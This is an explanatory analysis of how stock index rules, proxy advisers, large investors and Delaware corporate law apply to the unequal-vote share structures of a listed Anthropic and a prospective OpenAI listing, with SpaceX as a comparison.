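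FTSE Russell set a minimum for free-float shareholders' voting power instead of banning companies with unequal votes. According to Board Agenda, 68% of those FTSE Russell consulted wanted a minimum. FTSE Russell's *Minimum voting rights hurdle* (2023) requires free-float shareholders to hold more than 5% of a company's votes, and gave existing index members five years to comply. The rule applies only in developed markets. FTSE Russell divides the votes that free-float shareholders hold by all the company's votes, including those of unlisted shares. In its worked example, a company has 100 million listed shares with one vote each, 65% of them in free float, and 300 million unlisted shares with ten votes each. Free-float shareholders hold 65 million of 3.1 billion votes, or 2.1%, so the company fails.

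A company can pass this test even if its founder has overwhelming control. If insiders hold stock with ten votes a share and everyone else's shares carry one vote and trade freely, the company qualifies until the insiders own about 65% of it, which gives them 95% of the votes. IR Impact's *Industry view* (2017) noted that the rule left companies a lot of room.

MSCI, whose indexes many international funds follow, also consulted in 2017. The next year it decided to keep companies with unequal votes in its main indexes at full weight and to publish separate indexes that adjust each company's weight for voting power. Investors who object to unequal votes can use those, but a fund that tracks a standard MSCI index still buys these companies' shares.

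The Nasdaq-100, which covers 100 of the largest nonfinancial companies on Nasdaq, has long included Alphabet and Meta, whose founders have extra votes. The fifth provider is the Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP), founded at the University of Chicago. Vanguard's largest US stock fund follows one of its indexes. Morningstar bought CRSP in February 2026 and renamed the indexes in July. Under the current methodology (Morningstar 2026), unequal voting rights do not affect a company's eligibility.

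| Index | Policy on unequal votes | Earliest entry for a very large new listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | None since April 2023 | 12 months, and only with a profit |
| S&P Total Market Index | None | After about 5 trading days |
| Russell US indexes (FTSE Russell) | More than 5% of votes in public hands | After 5 trading days |
| MSCI's main indexes | None; separate vote-adjusted indexes | After about 10 trading days |
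| Nasdaq-100 | None | After about 15 trading days, if among the 40 largest |
| Morningstar US indexes (formerly CRSP) | None | After 5 trading days |

The waiting times come mainly from Vanguard's *Anthropic's IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026), a guide for financial advisers.

### Faster entry for very large companies

Several of those waiting times are new. In the first half of 2026, with SpaceX about to list and Anthropic and OpenAI expected to follow, index providers reconsidered rules written for much smaller offerings. The most important of these rules set a minimum free float. Many indexes required 10% or more, but very large companies were planning to sell only about 5% of their shares.

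CRSP changed its rules first. Before 27 April, a new listing needed a float of at least 10% of its shares to enter CRSP's indexes quickly. From that date, a company could qualify through the dollar value of its float, even if the float was a small percentage of its shares. The minimum was 0.005% of the whole eligible market, or about $3.3 billion by CRSP's estimate. SpaceX joined in June with a float of 4.5%.

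FTSE Russell had admitted new listings to its Russell indexes only at quarterly reviews. On 26 May it adopted a fast route for companies big enough to rank among the 500 largest. It had also asked clients whether to exempt companies of that size from its 5% minimums for float and votes. FTSE Russell said it linked the two minimums because a company that sells less than 5% of its shares can fail the voting test even if every share has one vote.

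A waiver did not get enough support from clients, and FTSE Russell said it had changed neither minimum. But it added an exception for lock-ups, which are agreements that stop insiders and early investors from selling for some months after a listing. A company that misses a minimum because of lock-ups can still enter at once if their expiry will lift it above the minimum within 12 months. FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026) applied this exception to SpaceX, which was then expected to sell about $70 billion of stock, or 4.7% of the company at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its lock-ups were to end between 180 and 366 days after the offering, and FTSE Russell expected both the float and the public's votes to pass 5% in that time.

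The New York City Comptroller, who later asked Anthropic to pause its offering, objected in the *Letter to the London Stock Exchange Group and FTSE Russell*, warning of "a race to the bottom" and of exposing clients to unprecedented volatility. The complaint has some merit, since index providers compete for fees from the same fund managers, and one that waits while its rivals add a trillion-dollar company risks looking out of date. But the exception only postpones the voting test, so a company whose public shareholders will never hold 5% of the votes still cannot use it.

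S&P considered similar changes for the S&P 500 and rejected them all. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) announced on 4 June that companies must still trade for 12 months before joining, not the six it had proposed. They must also have a float factor of at least 10% and report a profit under US accounting rules, in the latest quarter and over the last four combined. S&P said size alone should not earn a company an exception. SpaceX failed all three tests, according to Wealth Professional's *S&P holds firm on profitability and locks SpaceX out of the 500*. S&P did open its broadest indexes to companies with a small float if that float is valuable enough.

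The S&P 500's three tests delay SpaceX and Anthropic, but none of them concerns voting rights, so they would apply equally to a company with one vote per share.

### How quickly SpaceX and Anthropic got in

SpaceX joined the Russell 1000, an index of roughly the thousand largest US companies, about a week after its debut in June, and the Nasdaq-100 in less than a month. Anthropic has to wait slightly longer because it listed close to the December reviews, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026). FTSE Russell indicated in a notice that Anthropic would join the Russell 1000 after trading on 11 December.

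MSCI scheduled Anthropic's addition for 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Vanguard expected its funds that follow Morningstar's indexes to add the stock after the fifth trading day, 25 November. On 3 December, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would enter the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, together with the index's annual changes. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) noted that SpaceX had benefited from the same rules.

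SpaceX and Anthropic cannot enter the S&P 500 until they complete 12 months of trading, in June 2027 and November 2027 respectively, and both will still need an accounting profit. Anthropic's S-1 shows positive cash flow, but that does not establish a profit, because large costs such as share awards to staff and equipment depreciation reduce profit without using cash in the period.

### Anthropic's float

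The free-float percentage depends on how many shares Anthropic has in total. According to its prospectus, the company's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The valuation and offer price imply about 18 billion. The two totals would be consistent if the 5% was calculated before the company issued new shares. The 980 million shares in the public offering are therefore between 5.4% and 5.8% of the total.

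This just exceeds FTSE Russell's minimum of 5% of all the shares a company has issued. On the higher count, the margin is only about 77 million shares, worth $6.4 billion at the offer price. If buyers whom FTSE Russell treats as restricted had taken more than that, Anthropic would have needed the lock-up exception for its float too. The underwriters' extra 147 million shares bring the float to about 6.2%.

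S&P Dow Jones Indices appears to calculate differently. It counts unlisted classes when it measures a company's size but does not combine them with the listed class. If it compares the float with only the roughly 12 billion Class A shares, the public offering makes up 8.2% of them, and the underwriters' shares raise that to about 9.4%. EconoTimes reported that up to 303 million more securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December. If those are all Class A shares that S&P would count as float, Anthropic would then pass the 10% test, and only the 12-month wait and the profit test would remain.

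Anthropic's offering is large enough to avoid a wait under Morningstar's rules. Its float was worth $81 billion at the offer price, about 25 times the value CRSP gave in April. Under the old percentage rule, Anthropic would probably have had to wait. The stock should also pass the new test for S&P's broadest indexes, which requires a float worth at least a tenth of the value of the 100th-largest company. It would fail only if that company were worth more than $800 billion.

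### Anthropic's votes

FTSE Russell's formula includes the votes of unlisted shares, so it should count the founder share. That brings the general vote to about 24 billion, twice the number of Class A shares. This total excludes Class E, the employees' stock.

The formula has no obvious place for the Trust's Class T share, which votes only on directors. FTSE Russell's published guidance covers shares with more or fewer votes, but not shares that elect particular directors. A literal reading would give Class T no votes, or perhaps one. The table's last column instead weights votes by the directors they help elect. The public votes on only three of the seven seats, so its percentage falls by more than half.

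| Class A shares in public hands | Share of the general vote, counting the founder share | Share of votes for directors, also counting Class T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 980 million (public offering) | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 1,127 million (with the underwriters' option) | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 1,430 million (if 303 million more are released) | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| About 10.3 billion (all Class A except the founders') | 43% | 18% |

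On these estimates, Anthropic missed the 5% voting minimum at its listing. Without the founder share, the public offering alone would have carried about 8% of the vote. The result is close, though, because counting the underwriters' shares, Anthropic would pass if it had fewer than about 11.2 billion Class A shares instead of 12 billion.

The shortfall is temporary because it results from lock-ups. About 1.2 billion Class A shares in public hands would be enough, and most of the stock held by staff and early investors should become tradable within a year. Even if FTSE Russell counted the Trust's seats, 2.8 billion shares would be enough, which is less than a quarter of Class A.

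FTSE Russell rechecks members' votes every June, using data from the end of April, and removes companies that fail. A company could therefore lose its place if it later cut the public's votes below 5%. Nasdaq's listing rule would probably stop Anthropic long before the public's votes fell that low. S&P applies its criteria only when it adds a company and does not normally remove one that later falls short.

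### The same tests on an OpenAI listing

Suppose OpenAI Group has 1,000 shares, each with one vote on mergers, charter changes and other matters, while the Foundation keeps the sole right to appoint directors. If the company sold 100 new shares to the public, the public would own 100 of 1,100 shares, or 9.1%, and the same percentage of the ordinary votes. OpenAI would pass both of FTSE Russell's minimums on the first day, more easily than Anthropic did, because it has no founder share to dilute the public's votes.

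Yet public shareholders would elect no directors, so OpenAI would score zero if FTSE Russell measured votes by the directors they elect. No lock-up expiry could change that. OpenAI's eligibility could therefore depend on whether FTSE Russell measures votes this way, which its guidance does not cover. FTSE Russell could reasonably argue that votes on mergers count, and OpenAI's shareholders can also dismiss up to a third of the directors in a year.

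If OpenAI sold only 50 new shares, the public would own 4.8% and the company would need the lock-up exception. If it sold stock with no vote, as Snap did, public shareholders would have no votes under any reading, and FTSE Russell would have to exclude it. That gives OpenAI some reason to let public shareholders vote on ordinary matters, even if the Foundation keeps control of the board.

Morningstar would probably admit OpenAI after five trading days, because it does not test voting rights and the 100 new shares would be worth $125 billion if OpenAI were valued at $1.25 trillion before the offering. OpenAI could join the Nasdaq-100 only if it listed on Nasdaq rather than the New York Stock Exchange. If it listed in 2027, it could not join the S&P 500 until 2028, and then only if it had made a profit.

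### Did exclusion deter anyone?

The strongest evidence against S&P's 2017 exclusion is that Lyft, Pinterest, Airbnb and Palantir all listed with unequal votes in 2019 and 2020, when S&P would not have added them. Palantir used the adjustable founder votes that Anthropic later imitated, so the rule did not prevent the design that now gives Anthropic's founders their majority. After S&P reversed the rule, it added Airbnb and Palantir to the S&P 500, though neither had given up its founders' extra votes.

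These large, sought-after companies were the most able to do without index funds. The exclusion may have led smaller companies to give up unequal votes to stay eligible, which the list would not show. The exclusion was also weak by design. S&P kept Alphabet and Facebook in its indexes, funds tracking MSCI and CRSP indexes kept buying shares with unequal votes, and a new company that was losing money could not have joined the S&P 500 for years anyway. A founder who chose unequal votes therefore gained immediate control and gave up a benefit that was years away.

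FTSE Russell's rule may have done more, though its aim is narrow. It gives a company a reason not to sell the public shares with no votes, as Snap did, since even a few votes for the public can be enough to qualify. But Anthropic could give its founders 50.1% of the vote and still expect to meet the rule within months.

### How much index money is at stake

Before the offering, the bank Berenberg estimated that funds tracking all the main indexes could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic stock in the first month. The research firm Intropic put the purchases at 29% of the shares sold in the offering, according to Business Standard. That is about 284 million shares, or $24 billion at the offer price.

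Estimates of fund buying tied to the Nasdaq-100 alone vary widely. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cited a figure of about $6 billion, including about $4.5 billion from one fund, Invesco QQQ. JPMorgan expected more than $12 billion, according to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026).

The amounts are small for each saver. Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would at first make up 0.05% to 0.15% of its total US stock market fund, or $5 to $15 of every $10,000. The amounts will grow as lock-ups end. In *The Impact of Mega-IPOs on the CRSP Market Indexes* (2026), Morningstar expected those later purchases to affect index funds more than the first ones.

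For Anthropic, $19 billion equals almost a quarter of what the public offering raised at pricing, so a joint refusal by every provider could have hurt. But it would have had to come before the founders settled the share terms, because a listed company has little reason to reopen them. Anthropic also priced its shares above the marketed range, which suggests it could have found other buyers, perhaps at a lower price.

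### Owners who cannot sell

Critics of inclusion worry that a company has less reason to listen to shareholders who can neither outvote its controllers nor sell their shares. Investors who dislike a company's governance can normally sell, and if enough of them do, the falling price puts pressure on those in control. An index fund, however, has to keep the stock for as long as it stays in the index.

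Morningstar's *Big IPO Energy* (2026) answered a related objection about price by arguing that active managers should judge when to own a company and that a broad index should reflect the whole market. Savers do have some choice, since for now total-market funds hold Anthropic stock and S&P 500 funds do not. But many workers choose from a short list of retirement funds and would not think to check whether those funds hold shares with unequal votes.

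Index funds' votes would do little to entrench Anthropic's founders. The purchases that Berenberg and Intropic expected would carry about 1% of the general vote, and the founder share already outweighs everyone else. The funds could have a larger effect on the share price, since they might hold a quarter of the freely traded stock. If the trustees delayed a model and active investors sold, index funds would mostly keep their shares, because a fund that weights companies by market value does not need to trade when a price falls. That could make it easier for trustees to accept a delay. It would equally protect founders who lost investors' confidence by releasing a model too early.

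A stricter voting rule would not necessarily help the mission either. If providers admitted only companies whose public shareholders vote on at least some directors, a company whose founder wins every vote with ten-vote shares would pass, because the public still votes on every seat. Anthropic would also pass, since Class A holders vote on three seats. OpenAI, the only one of the three whose board answers to a charity, would fail.

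## Proxy advisers, large investors and the votes the public still has

Anthropic's public shareholders will probably first vote in 2027, because Nasdaq gives a newly listed company until a year after the end of its first financial year to hold an annual meeting. The founder share will decide nearly every item at that meeting. The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis can affect how many votes go against the company but will rarely change a result. If OpenAI lists, its public shareholders could win some votes, but they could not elect a director.

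### What shareholders can vote on

The founder share decides votes on "matters submitted to stockholders generally", in Anthropic's words. Delaware law, federal rules and Nasdaq's rules determine most of those matters. The table assumes that Anthropic's charter sets no higher thresholds and that OpenAI keeps its present terms when it lists.

| Vote | Anthropic | A listed OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
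| Electing directors | Three of seven seats; the founder share decides | None; the Foundation appoints all nine |
| Removing directors | The same three; the founder share decides | Up to a third of the board a year, by two-thirds of the votes |
| Executives' pay (advisory) | Founder share decides | Majority of ordinary votes |
| Auditor (by custom) | Founder share decides | Majority of ordinary votes |
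| New stock plans for staff | Founder share decides | Majority of ordinary votes |
| Merger or sale of the company | Founder share decides, once the board agrees | Board, a majority of ordinary votes and the Foundation |
| Charter changes | Founder share decides, once the board agrees, unless the change would harm Class A or Class T, which then vote separately | Board, a majority of ordinary votes and, on protected matters, the Foundation |
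| Shareholder proposals | Founder share decides | Majority of ordinary votes |
| Ending the mission body's powers | 85% of shareholders | None; the Foundation decides |

Federal law has required listed companies to hold an advisory vote on executives' pay since 2011, though boards may ignore the result. Young companies with revenue below about $1.2 billion may delay the vote, but Anthropic is far too large to qualify.

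Shareholder proposals will take longer to arrive. To submit one under the SEC's rule, a shareholder must have held at least $25,000 of voting stock for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Someone who bought about 300 Anthropic shares at the offer price could submit a proposal no earlier than late November 2027, probably too late for the first annual meeting. Staff and early investors who already held voting stock might qualify sooner.

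Companies have also gained more freedom to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot. In late 2025, SEC staff stopped giving opinions, in most cases and for the coming season, on companies' plans to exclude proposals. Cooley's *Glass Lewis Issues 2026 US Benchmark Policy Guidelines* (2025) noted that Glass Lewis had not explained how it would evaluate companies that excluded proposals under this change.

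Public shareholders would have real power over one kind of deal at Anthropic, a buyout of the other shareholders by the founders. Delaware's 2025 reforms would shield the buyout from most lawsuits only if an independent committee approved it and it won most of the votes cast by shareholders with no interest in the deal, which would exclude the founders.

OpenAI's shareholders would have more influence over ordinary business than Anthropic's. After a listing that added 10% more shares, the Foundation would hold about 20% of OpenAI's votes and Microsoft about 21%. If both supported an executive pay plan, about five-sixths of the remaining votes would have to oppose it to defeat it. If Microsoft opposed the plan, defeating it would take less than two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation, including Microsoft's. The board could still keep the plan, but it would have lost a public vote, which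 can't happen at Anthropic while the founders agree.

### What ISS and Glass Lewis recommend

ISS generally advises its clients to vote against directors of companies whose shares carry unequal votes. Baker Botts' *ISS Releases Policy Updates for 2026 Annual Shareholder Meetings* lists the exceptions as limited partnerships, cases where the extra votes are too few to matter, and certain sunsets. The sunset exception covers newly public companies whose unequal votes end within seven years of listing. ISS also considers new director candidates case by case, according to Akin Gump's *ISS and Glass Lewis Publish 2026 Benchmark Proxy Voting Policies*, because they may have had no part in creating the unequal votes.

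The rule used to cover only common stock. For meetings from February 2026, ISS also applies it to preferred stock, so a company can no longer avoid an adverse recommendation by putting its founder's extra votes in a preferred class (Bell, Ben-Tzur and Gartland, 2026, *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes*).

ISS has no special policy for a trust or charity that appoints directors, but its general policy seems to cover one. Its examples of unequal rights include share classes that cannot vote on all the same candidates. Anthropic's Class A holders cannot vote on the Trust's candidates, so the Trust's Class T share would probably count against the company even if the founder share did not exist. The same objection would apply to OpenAI's Class N. ISS makes no exception for a controller whose purpose is to protect a mission.

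Glass Lewis also considers seven years a reasonable sunset. At an established company without one, it generally recommends voting against the chair of the board's governance committee. It usually gives newly listed companies about a year to bring their governance up to standard, but not if their founding documents severely restrict shareholders' rights. When a company adopted unequal votes at its offering, Glass Lewis has opposed the directors who were on the board at the time, unless the company promised an early shareholder vote on the structure or included a sunset. Under its *2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, Glass Lewis now also checks for clauses that force shareholders into arbitration when it reviews a company's terms after an offering.

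Both advisers dislike staggered boards. ISS may oppose directors who adopted one before a listing, though it is more lenient if the company will drop it within seven years. Glass Lewis favours electing every director annually, as most large US companies now do. Anthropic's staggered terms will start only when the founder share lapses, but because they are already planned, an adviser could object to them at the first annual meeting.

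ISS and Glass Lewis could disagree over Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee. ISS normally opposes executives who sit on that committee, even at controlled companies. Glass Lewis is more lenient when one holder controls the company, reasoning that the holder has a right to choose directors.

### Why Anthropic's lapse rule falls short

The founder share has no fixed end date. It ends when enough founders have left, and some of the seven could stay for 20 or 30 years. The founders will have the option to surrender the share after ten years, but that is three years past the advisers' limit.

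Another ISS exception is for companies that let outside shareholders vote regularly, with binding effect, on whether to keep the structure. Anthropic's shareholders can vote to end the Trust, but the 85% threshold includes founders and staff, and nothing requires a regular vote.

ISS also accepts some temporary extra votes when their holder must cast them in the same proportions as everyone else's. Companies sometimes issue such stock to get enough votes for a routine proposal when many small shareholders don't vote. Anthropic's founder share follows the Class A vote only when the founders deadlock, and otherwise it is meant to let the founders win.

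A sunset that satisfied the advisers would change who protects the mission. If the founder share expired in November 2033 and the Trust kept its seats, investors instead of the founders would elect three directors to sit alongside the Trust's. If the Trust's rights expired too, investors could elect the whole board. Glass Lewis says its standard policy aims to promote long-term shareholder value, so it has no particular reason to prefer control by a body that protects the mission to control by investors.

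### What large investors want

The Council of Institutional Investors has the same seven-year limit on unequal votes as the advisers. The largest fund managers broadly agree with the principle but tend to apply it less strictly. BlackRock prefers one vote per share but accepts unequal votes at newly public companies for a limited time. Vanguard generally supports proposals to give all shares equal votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also wants unequal votes at newly public companies to be temporary. None of these policies has an exception for AI companies or public benefit corporations.

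Managers of index funds seldom comment on a particular company before it holds a vote. Public pension officials, especially New York City's comptroller, have been more outspoken about Anthropic. They have less business to lose, since fund managers compete to run companies' retirement plans and may not want to offend executives.

Since February 2025 fund managers have had a legal reason for caution as well. SEC staff said that an investor with more than 5% of a company's voting shares could lose the right to file a short ownership report if it made its support for directors conditional on changes such as ending a staggered board. The longer report requires much more work and disclosure from a fund manager with thousands of holdings. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they studied the guidance. Managers can still vote against directors, but they have to be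 careful about threatening to do so.

Some pension funds can sell their shares. When Ben & Jerry's independent directors angered supporters of Israel in 2021, several US states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of shares in its owner, Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). The sales amounted to less than 1% of Unilever's market value, and the states were objecting to a political decision rather than to the directors' special powers.

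### How far the advice reaches

Proxy advisers can only recommend how to vote on candidates who are on the ballot. Three Anthropic directors will be on it, and the founder share can elect all three even if every other shareholder votes against them. The Trust chooses the other four without a public vote.

Glass Lewis may recommend votes against directors if a board's poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. At Anthropic, however, the Trust elected both members of the safety and risk committee, the directors with the most responsibility for safety. Glass Lewis could criticise them in its report, but its clients could not vote against them. The same problem would arise if a Trust director chaired the governance committee, because Glass Lewis usually holds that committee's chair responsible for unequal voting rights.

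At OpenAI, proxy advisers could not recommend votes against any director at an ordinary annual meeting, because public shareholders would elect none. They could support an attempt to dismiss directors, but the attempt would need Microsoft's votes, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

The advisers have somewhat more leverage in the pay vote. ISS expects a board to respond when less than 70% of the votes cast support executives' pay. Anthropic's founders have about 57% of the general vote, counting their own Class A shares. Even if everyone voted, about 70% of the other shareholders' votes would have to oppose a pay plan before support fell below ISS's threshold.

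Glass Lewis expects a board to respond once 20% of the votes go against it. Just under half of the votes outside the founders' control would reach that threshold. At companies with unequal votes, Glass Lewis also examines how shareholders unconnected to insiders voted. Anyone can estimate this for Anthropic, because the company must publish the vote counts within four business days and the number of votes on the founder share can be calculated from the number of Class A shares.

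A large protest vote could embarrass the board and affect what the trustees hear from investors, but advisers' disapproval does not seem to have deterred many founders. The council and the advisers campaigned against unequal voting rights for much of the last decade. Jay Ritter's figures, which Lichtenberg cites, show that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 still had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

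According to Georgeson, ISS's 2026 update also ended its general support for proposals on human rights, political spending, diversity and climate, which it now judges case by case. A proposal asking Anthropic or OpenAI to report on how governments use the company's models could count as a human rights proposal.

### A deadlock among the founders

Four of Anthropic's seven founders must agree on how to vote their share, so they can deadlock on a yes-or-no question only if a founder abstains or leaves. Popular AI reads the S-1 as requiring a majority of the "continuing founders". If one founder left, the remaining six could split three against three.

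Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish a yearly list of models it has delayed for safety reasons. Three founders support the proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. The founders' own Class A holdings are about equal, so their votes cancel out. The founder share then follows the split among all Class A votes, so the side with the most Class A votes wins overall.

Public investors would still have a small share of the votes. At the listing they held about 1.1 billion of roughly 12 billion Class A shares, while staff and earlier investors held about 9.2 billion. If every public shareholder supported the proposal and every other holder voted, it would pass with about 44% of the shares held by staff and earlier investors. If no public shareholders voted, it would need half.

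The advisers' influence in a deadlock between the founders would therefore depend on when it happened. In the first year, employees and venture investors would decide the result, and many of them would give more weight to the founders' views than to ISS's. After several years of insider selling, institutional investors that follow the advisers or vote by similar policies could own most of Class A, and they would then decide the result.

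A board election would work the same way. If the founders cannot agree on a candidate for one of the three seats, investors might choose who fills it. This gives the founders a strong incentive to settle disputes privately, and outsiders may never learn of them.

### Elections after the founder share lapses

Once the founder share is gone, Class A holders would elect three directors on their own, and proxy advisers' recommendations would start to matter. Staggered terms would slow the effect. If each of the board's groups contained one of the three directors, replacing them all would take three annual meetings.

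If Anthropic put all three of those seats in the same group, shareholders could replace all three directors at one meeting, but only once every three years. A board that angered investors just after an election would have nearly three years to win back their support.

A proxy adviser's recommendation against a director may not be enough to remove that director. Under Delaware's default rule, the candidate with the most votes wins, so an unopposed director can be elected with a single vote. To unseat a director, investors would need a rival candidate, or Anthropic would need to adopt a rule requiring majority support. Since 2022, SEC rules have let shareholders choose individual candidates from both sides on one voting card, which makes it easier for a challenger to win a single seat.

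The three directors would need to persuade only one of the Trust's four to reach a majority, as the founders' side does today. A trustee who worries about commercial pressure should therefore care who wins the public seats, even though the Trust keeps most of the board.

ISS's objection to the structure would outlast the founders. Class A holders still could not vote on four of the seven directors, and directors' terms would by then be staggered. If ISS kept its present policy, it could recommend votes against the three publicly elected directors year after year because of powers that belong to the Trust. Replacing those directors would not remove the Trust's powers, though new directors might press the trustees to give up those powers.

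### The advisers' own decline

The firms that wrote these policies may have less influence by the time the policies apply to either company. Republican politicians accuse ISS and Glass Lewis of pushing social and environmental causes, and company executives have long complained that the two firms sway too many votes. The SEC tried to regulate their advice as a form of campaigning for votes, but a federal appeals court ruled in July 2025 that the law did not allow it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department to review the firms' conduct and the rules that apply to them.

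The Justice Department has since withdrawn a 1987 letter saying it would not take antitrust action against ISS, citing "significant competition concerns" about the market's concentration, according to Law360's *DOJ Pulls ISS Letter, Signals Possible Antitrust Enforcement*. The withdrawal removes a reassurance ISS had relied on for decades, though it is not a lawsuit. *ISS Announces Benchmark Policy Updates for the 2026 Proxy Season* (Breheny, Fox et al., 2025) lists legal and political pressure among the influences on ISS's latest policy changes.

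Glass Lewis will stop issuing "one size fits all" voting policies from 2027, according to Paul Weiss' *Glass Lewis Releases 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*. Clients will instead choose among several viewpoints, including one that generally follows management, or write their own policy. Anthropic will probably hold its first annual meeting after the change, so Glass Lewis may never apply its standard seven-year test to the company. Investors could still choose a policy that opposes unequal voting rights.

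Some fund managers are leaving proxy advisers. JPMorgan's asset management arm decided in January 2026 to stop using them for votes at US companies and use its own AI system instead. BlackRock and Vanguard already write their own voting policies, and both let some clients choose a different policy for their share of a fund's votes.

Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit somewhat from a weaker adviser industry, because fewer investors would automatically oppose their share structures. But close votes would be harder to predict. Two advisers with published rules can tell a company in advance what would win their support, whereas dozens of fund managers with private instructions may each want something different.

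## What public shareholders can enforce in court

Anthropic's listing made it far easier for a shareholder to sue the directors for neglecting the company's mission. Section 367 of Delaware's corporate law lets shareholders sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against other interests, but only if they own at least 2% of the company, alone or together. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

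At the offer valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic costs about $30 billion. Amazon and Google each own that much, but few others do, and a co-founder's stake is about 1.3%. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares, or one in every 750,000. Two hundred people with $10,000 each in shares could meet the $2 million minimum and sue together. They need to meet it only on the day they file, so a later fall in the share price would not end the case.

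Many Anthropic employees now own enough stock to sue alone, though awards that have not yet turned into shares would not count. A current or former employee is probably the person most likely to sue Anthropic for doing too little about safety. Savers who own Anthropic through an index fund cannot sue, because the fund owns the shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote charitable shareholders' stock. The two charities might still be able to sue, because a proxy normally transfers the vote but not the right to sue.

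Under a second rule, only people who already owned shares when the board made the disputed decision can sue on the company's behalf. So someone who first bought on Nasdaq cannot use such a suit to challenge the founder share.

### Why a balancing suit would probably fail

Suppose Anthropic's board reviews a safety report and approves a model after two weeks of testing instead of the eight its researchers wanted. Under section 365, the directors have met their duties if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A shareholder who sued because two weeks seemed reckless would almost certainly lose. If the board had chosen eight weeks instead, a shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would almost certainly lose too.

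Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict over balancing, so a plaintiff could not disqualify the Amodeis just because a launch would make them richer. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, so the charter can free those directors from paying damages. Anthropic's exhibits also include an indemnification contract, which companies usually use to promise to cover directors' legal costs. A plaintiff could still ask for a court order, but a judge would be more likely to tell the board to reconsider than to choose a release date.

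Most suits of this kind belong to the company, so the plaintiff must first ask the board to sue or show that at least half the directors (four on a full board of seven) could not judge the request fairly. The directors the Trust chose do not work for Anthropic, and a court would probably find that they could judge it fairly. The Trust's directors could therefore stop a suit brought to defend the mission.

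Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to people merely because the public benefit or the company's conduct affects them. A user or bystander harmed by a model would have to rely on other laws. Only shareholders can enforce the directors' balancing duty, and most of them bought the stock to make money.

The law does more to protect directors who choose the mission than to make them choose it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter. Its directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they distrusted him, because he offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth. The board of a public benefit corporation could weigh that distrust against the price.

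OpenAI's directors have stronger protection from shareholder lawsuits over safety decisions. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in 2025, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. An investor who sued over a costly safety delay would be objecting to something the company had promised to do.

### Suing after a disaster

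Shareholders have had more success with another kind of claim, which they can bring however few shares they own. Directors of Delaware companies must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most important to the business. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, shareholders argued that the board had no real system for overseeing aircraft safety. A judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

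Because these claims allege bad faith, a charter cannot excuse directors from damages. The claims are still hard to win, because the plaintiff must show that the board made no real attempt at oversight or knowingly ignored warnings. Anthropic could cite its safety and risk committee as evidence of oversight. Shareholders also normally sue only after the company has suffered a serious loss.

Plaintiffs often begin by demanding internal records. Even a small shareholder can do this with a proper reason, so a listing greatly increases the number of people who could. Amendments in 2025 limited most requests to formal documents such as board minutes and the papers that directors received. These documents would still show whether the committee had discussed a dangerous model before its release.

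### Controllers and conflicted deals

A shareholder who controls a Delaware company owes duties to the company and its other shareholders, because a controller could arrange deals that enrich itself at their expense. The same 2025 law rewrote section 144, which governs such deals, and defined a controlling stockholder as anyone whose stock carries most of the votes in electing a board majority, or who has a right to cause one to be elected. Neither test requires a claim on profits, so both the Trust and the Foundation should qualify.

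The founders' company is probably a controlling stockholder too, because it holds most of the votes in the general election of directors and its members run the business. Anthropic may therefore have two controlling stockholders.

| Controller | Basis for control | Where a conflict could arise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors | A deal that pays the trustees or extends their powers |
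| The founders' company | Holds 50.1% of the general vote | Payment for surrendering the founder share, or a purchase from a founder's other business |
| The Foundation | Appoints all nine of OpenAI Group's directors | A purchase of its shares, a change to its warrant, or payment for surrendering Class N |

Control alone does not make anyone liable. Courts examine a deal more closely when the controller is on the other side of it or gains something that other shareholders do not. A company can protect most such deals by giving a committee of disinterested directors the power to reject them, or by winning a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders. Otherwise, a deal challenged in court has to be fair to the company and its shareholders.

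The Trust will rarely face this problem because its stock pays nothing. A plaintiff might argue that delaying a model benefits the Trust by advancing its purpose, but Anthropic's charter gives the company the same purpose, so the benefit is hard to call private.

The Trust might face more risk when it dismisses a director. In a 2024 decision about Sears Hometown, a retailer, a Delaware judge held that a controller that uses its votes to change how a company is run must not knowingly harm the company or act with gross negligence. The 2025 amendments then barred damages against controllers for carelessness alone. Trustees who removed a director in good faith to prevent a dangerous release should therefore face little legal risk.

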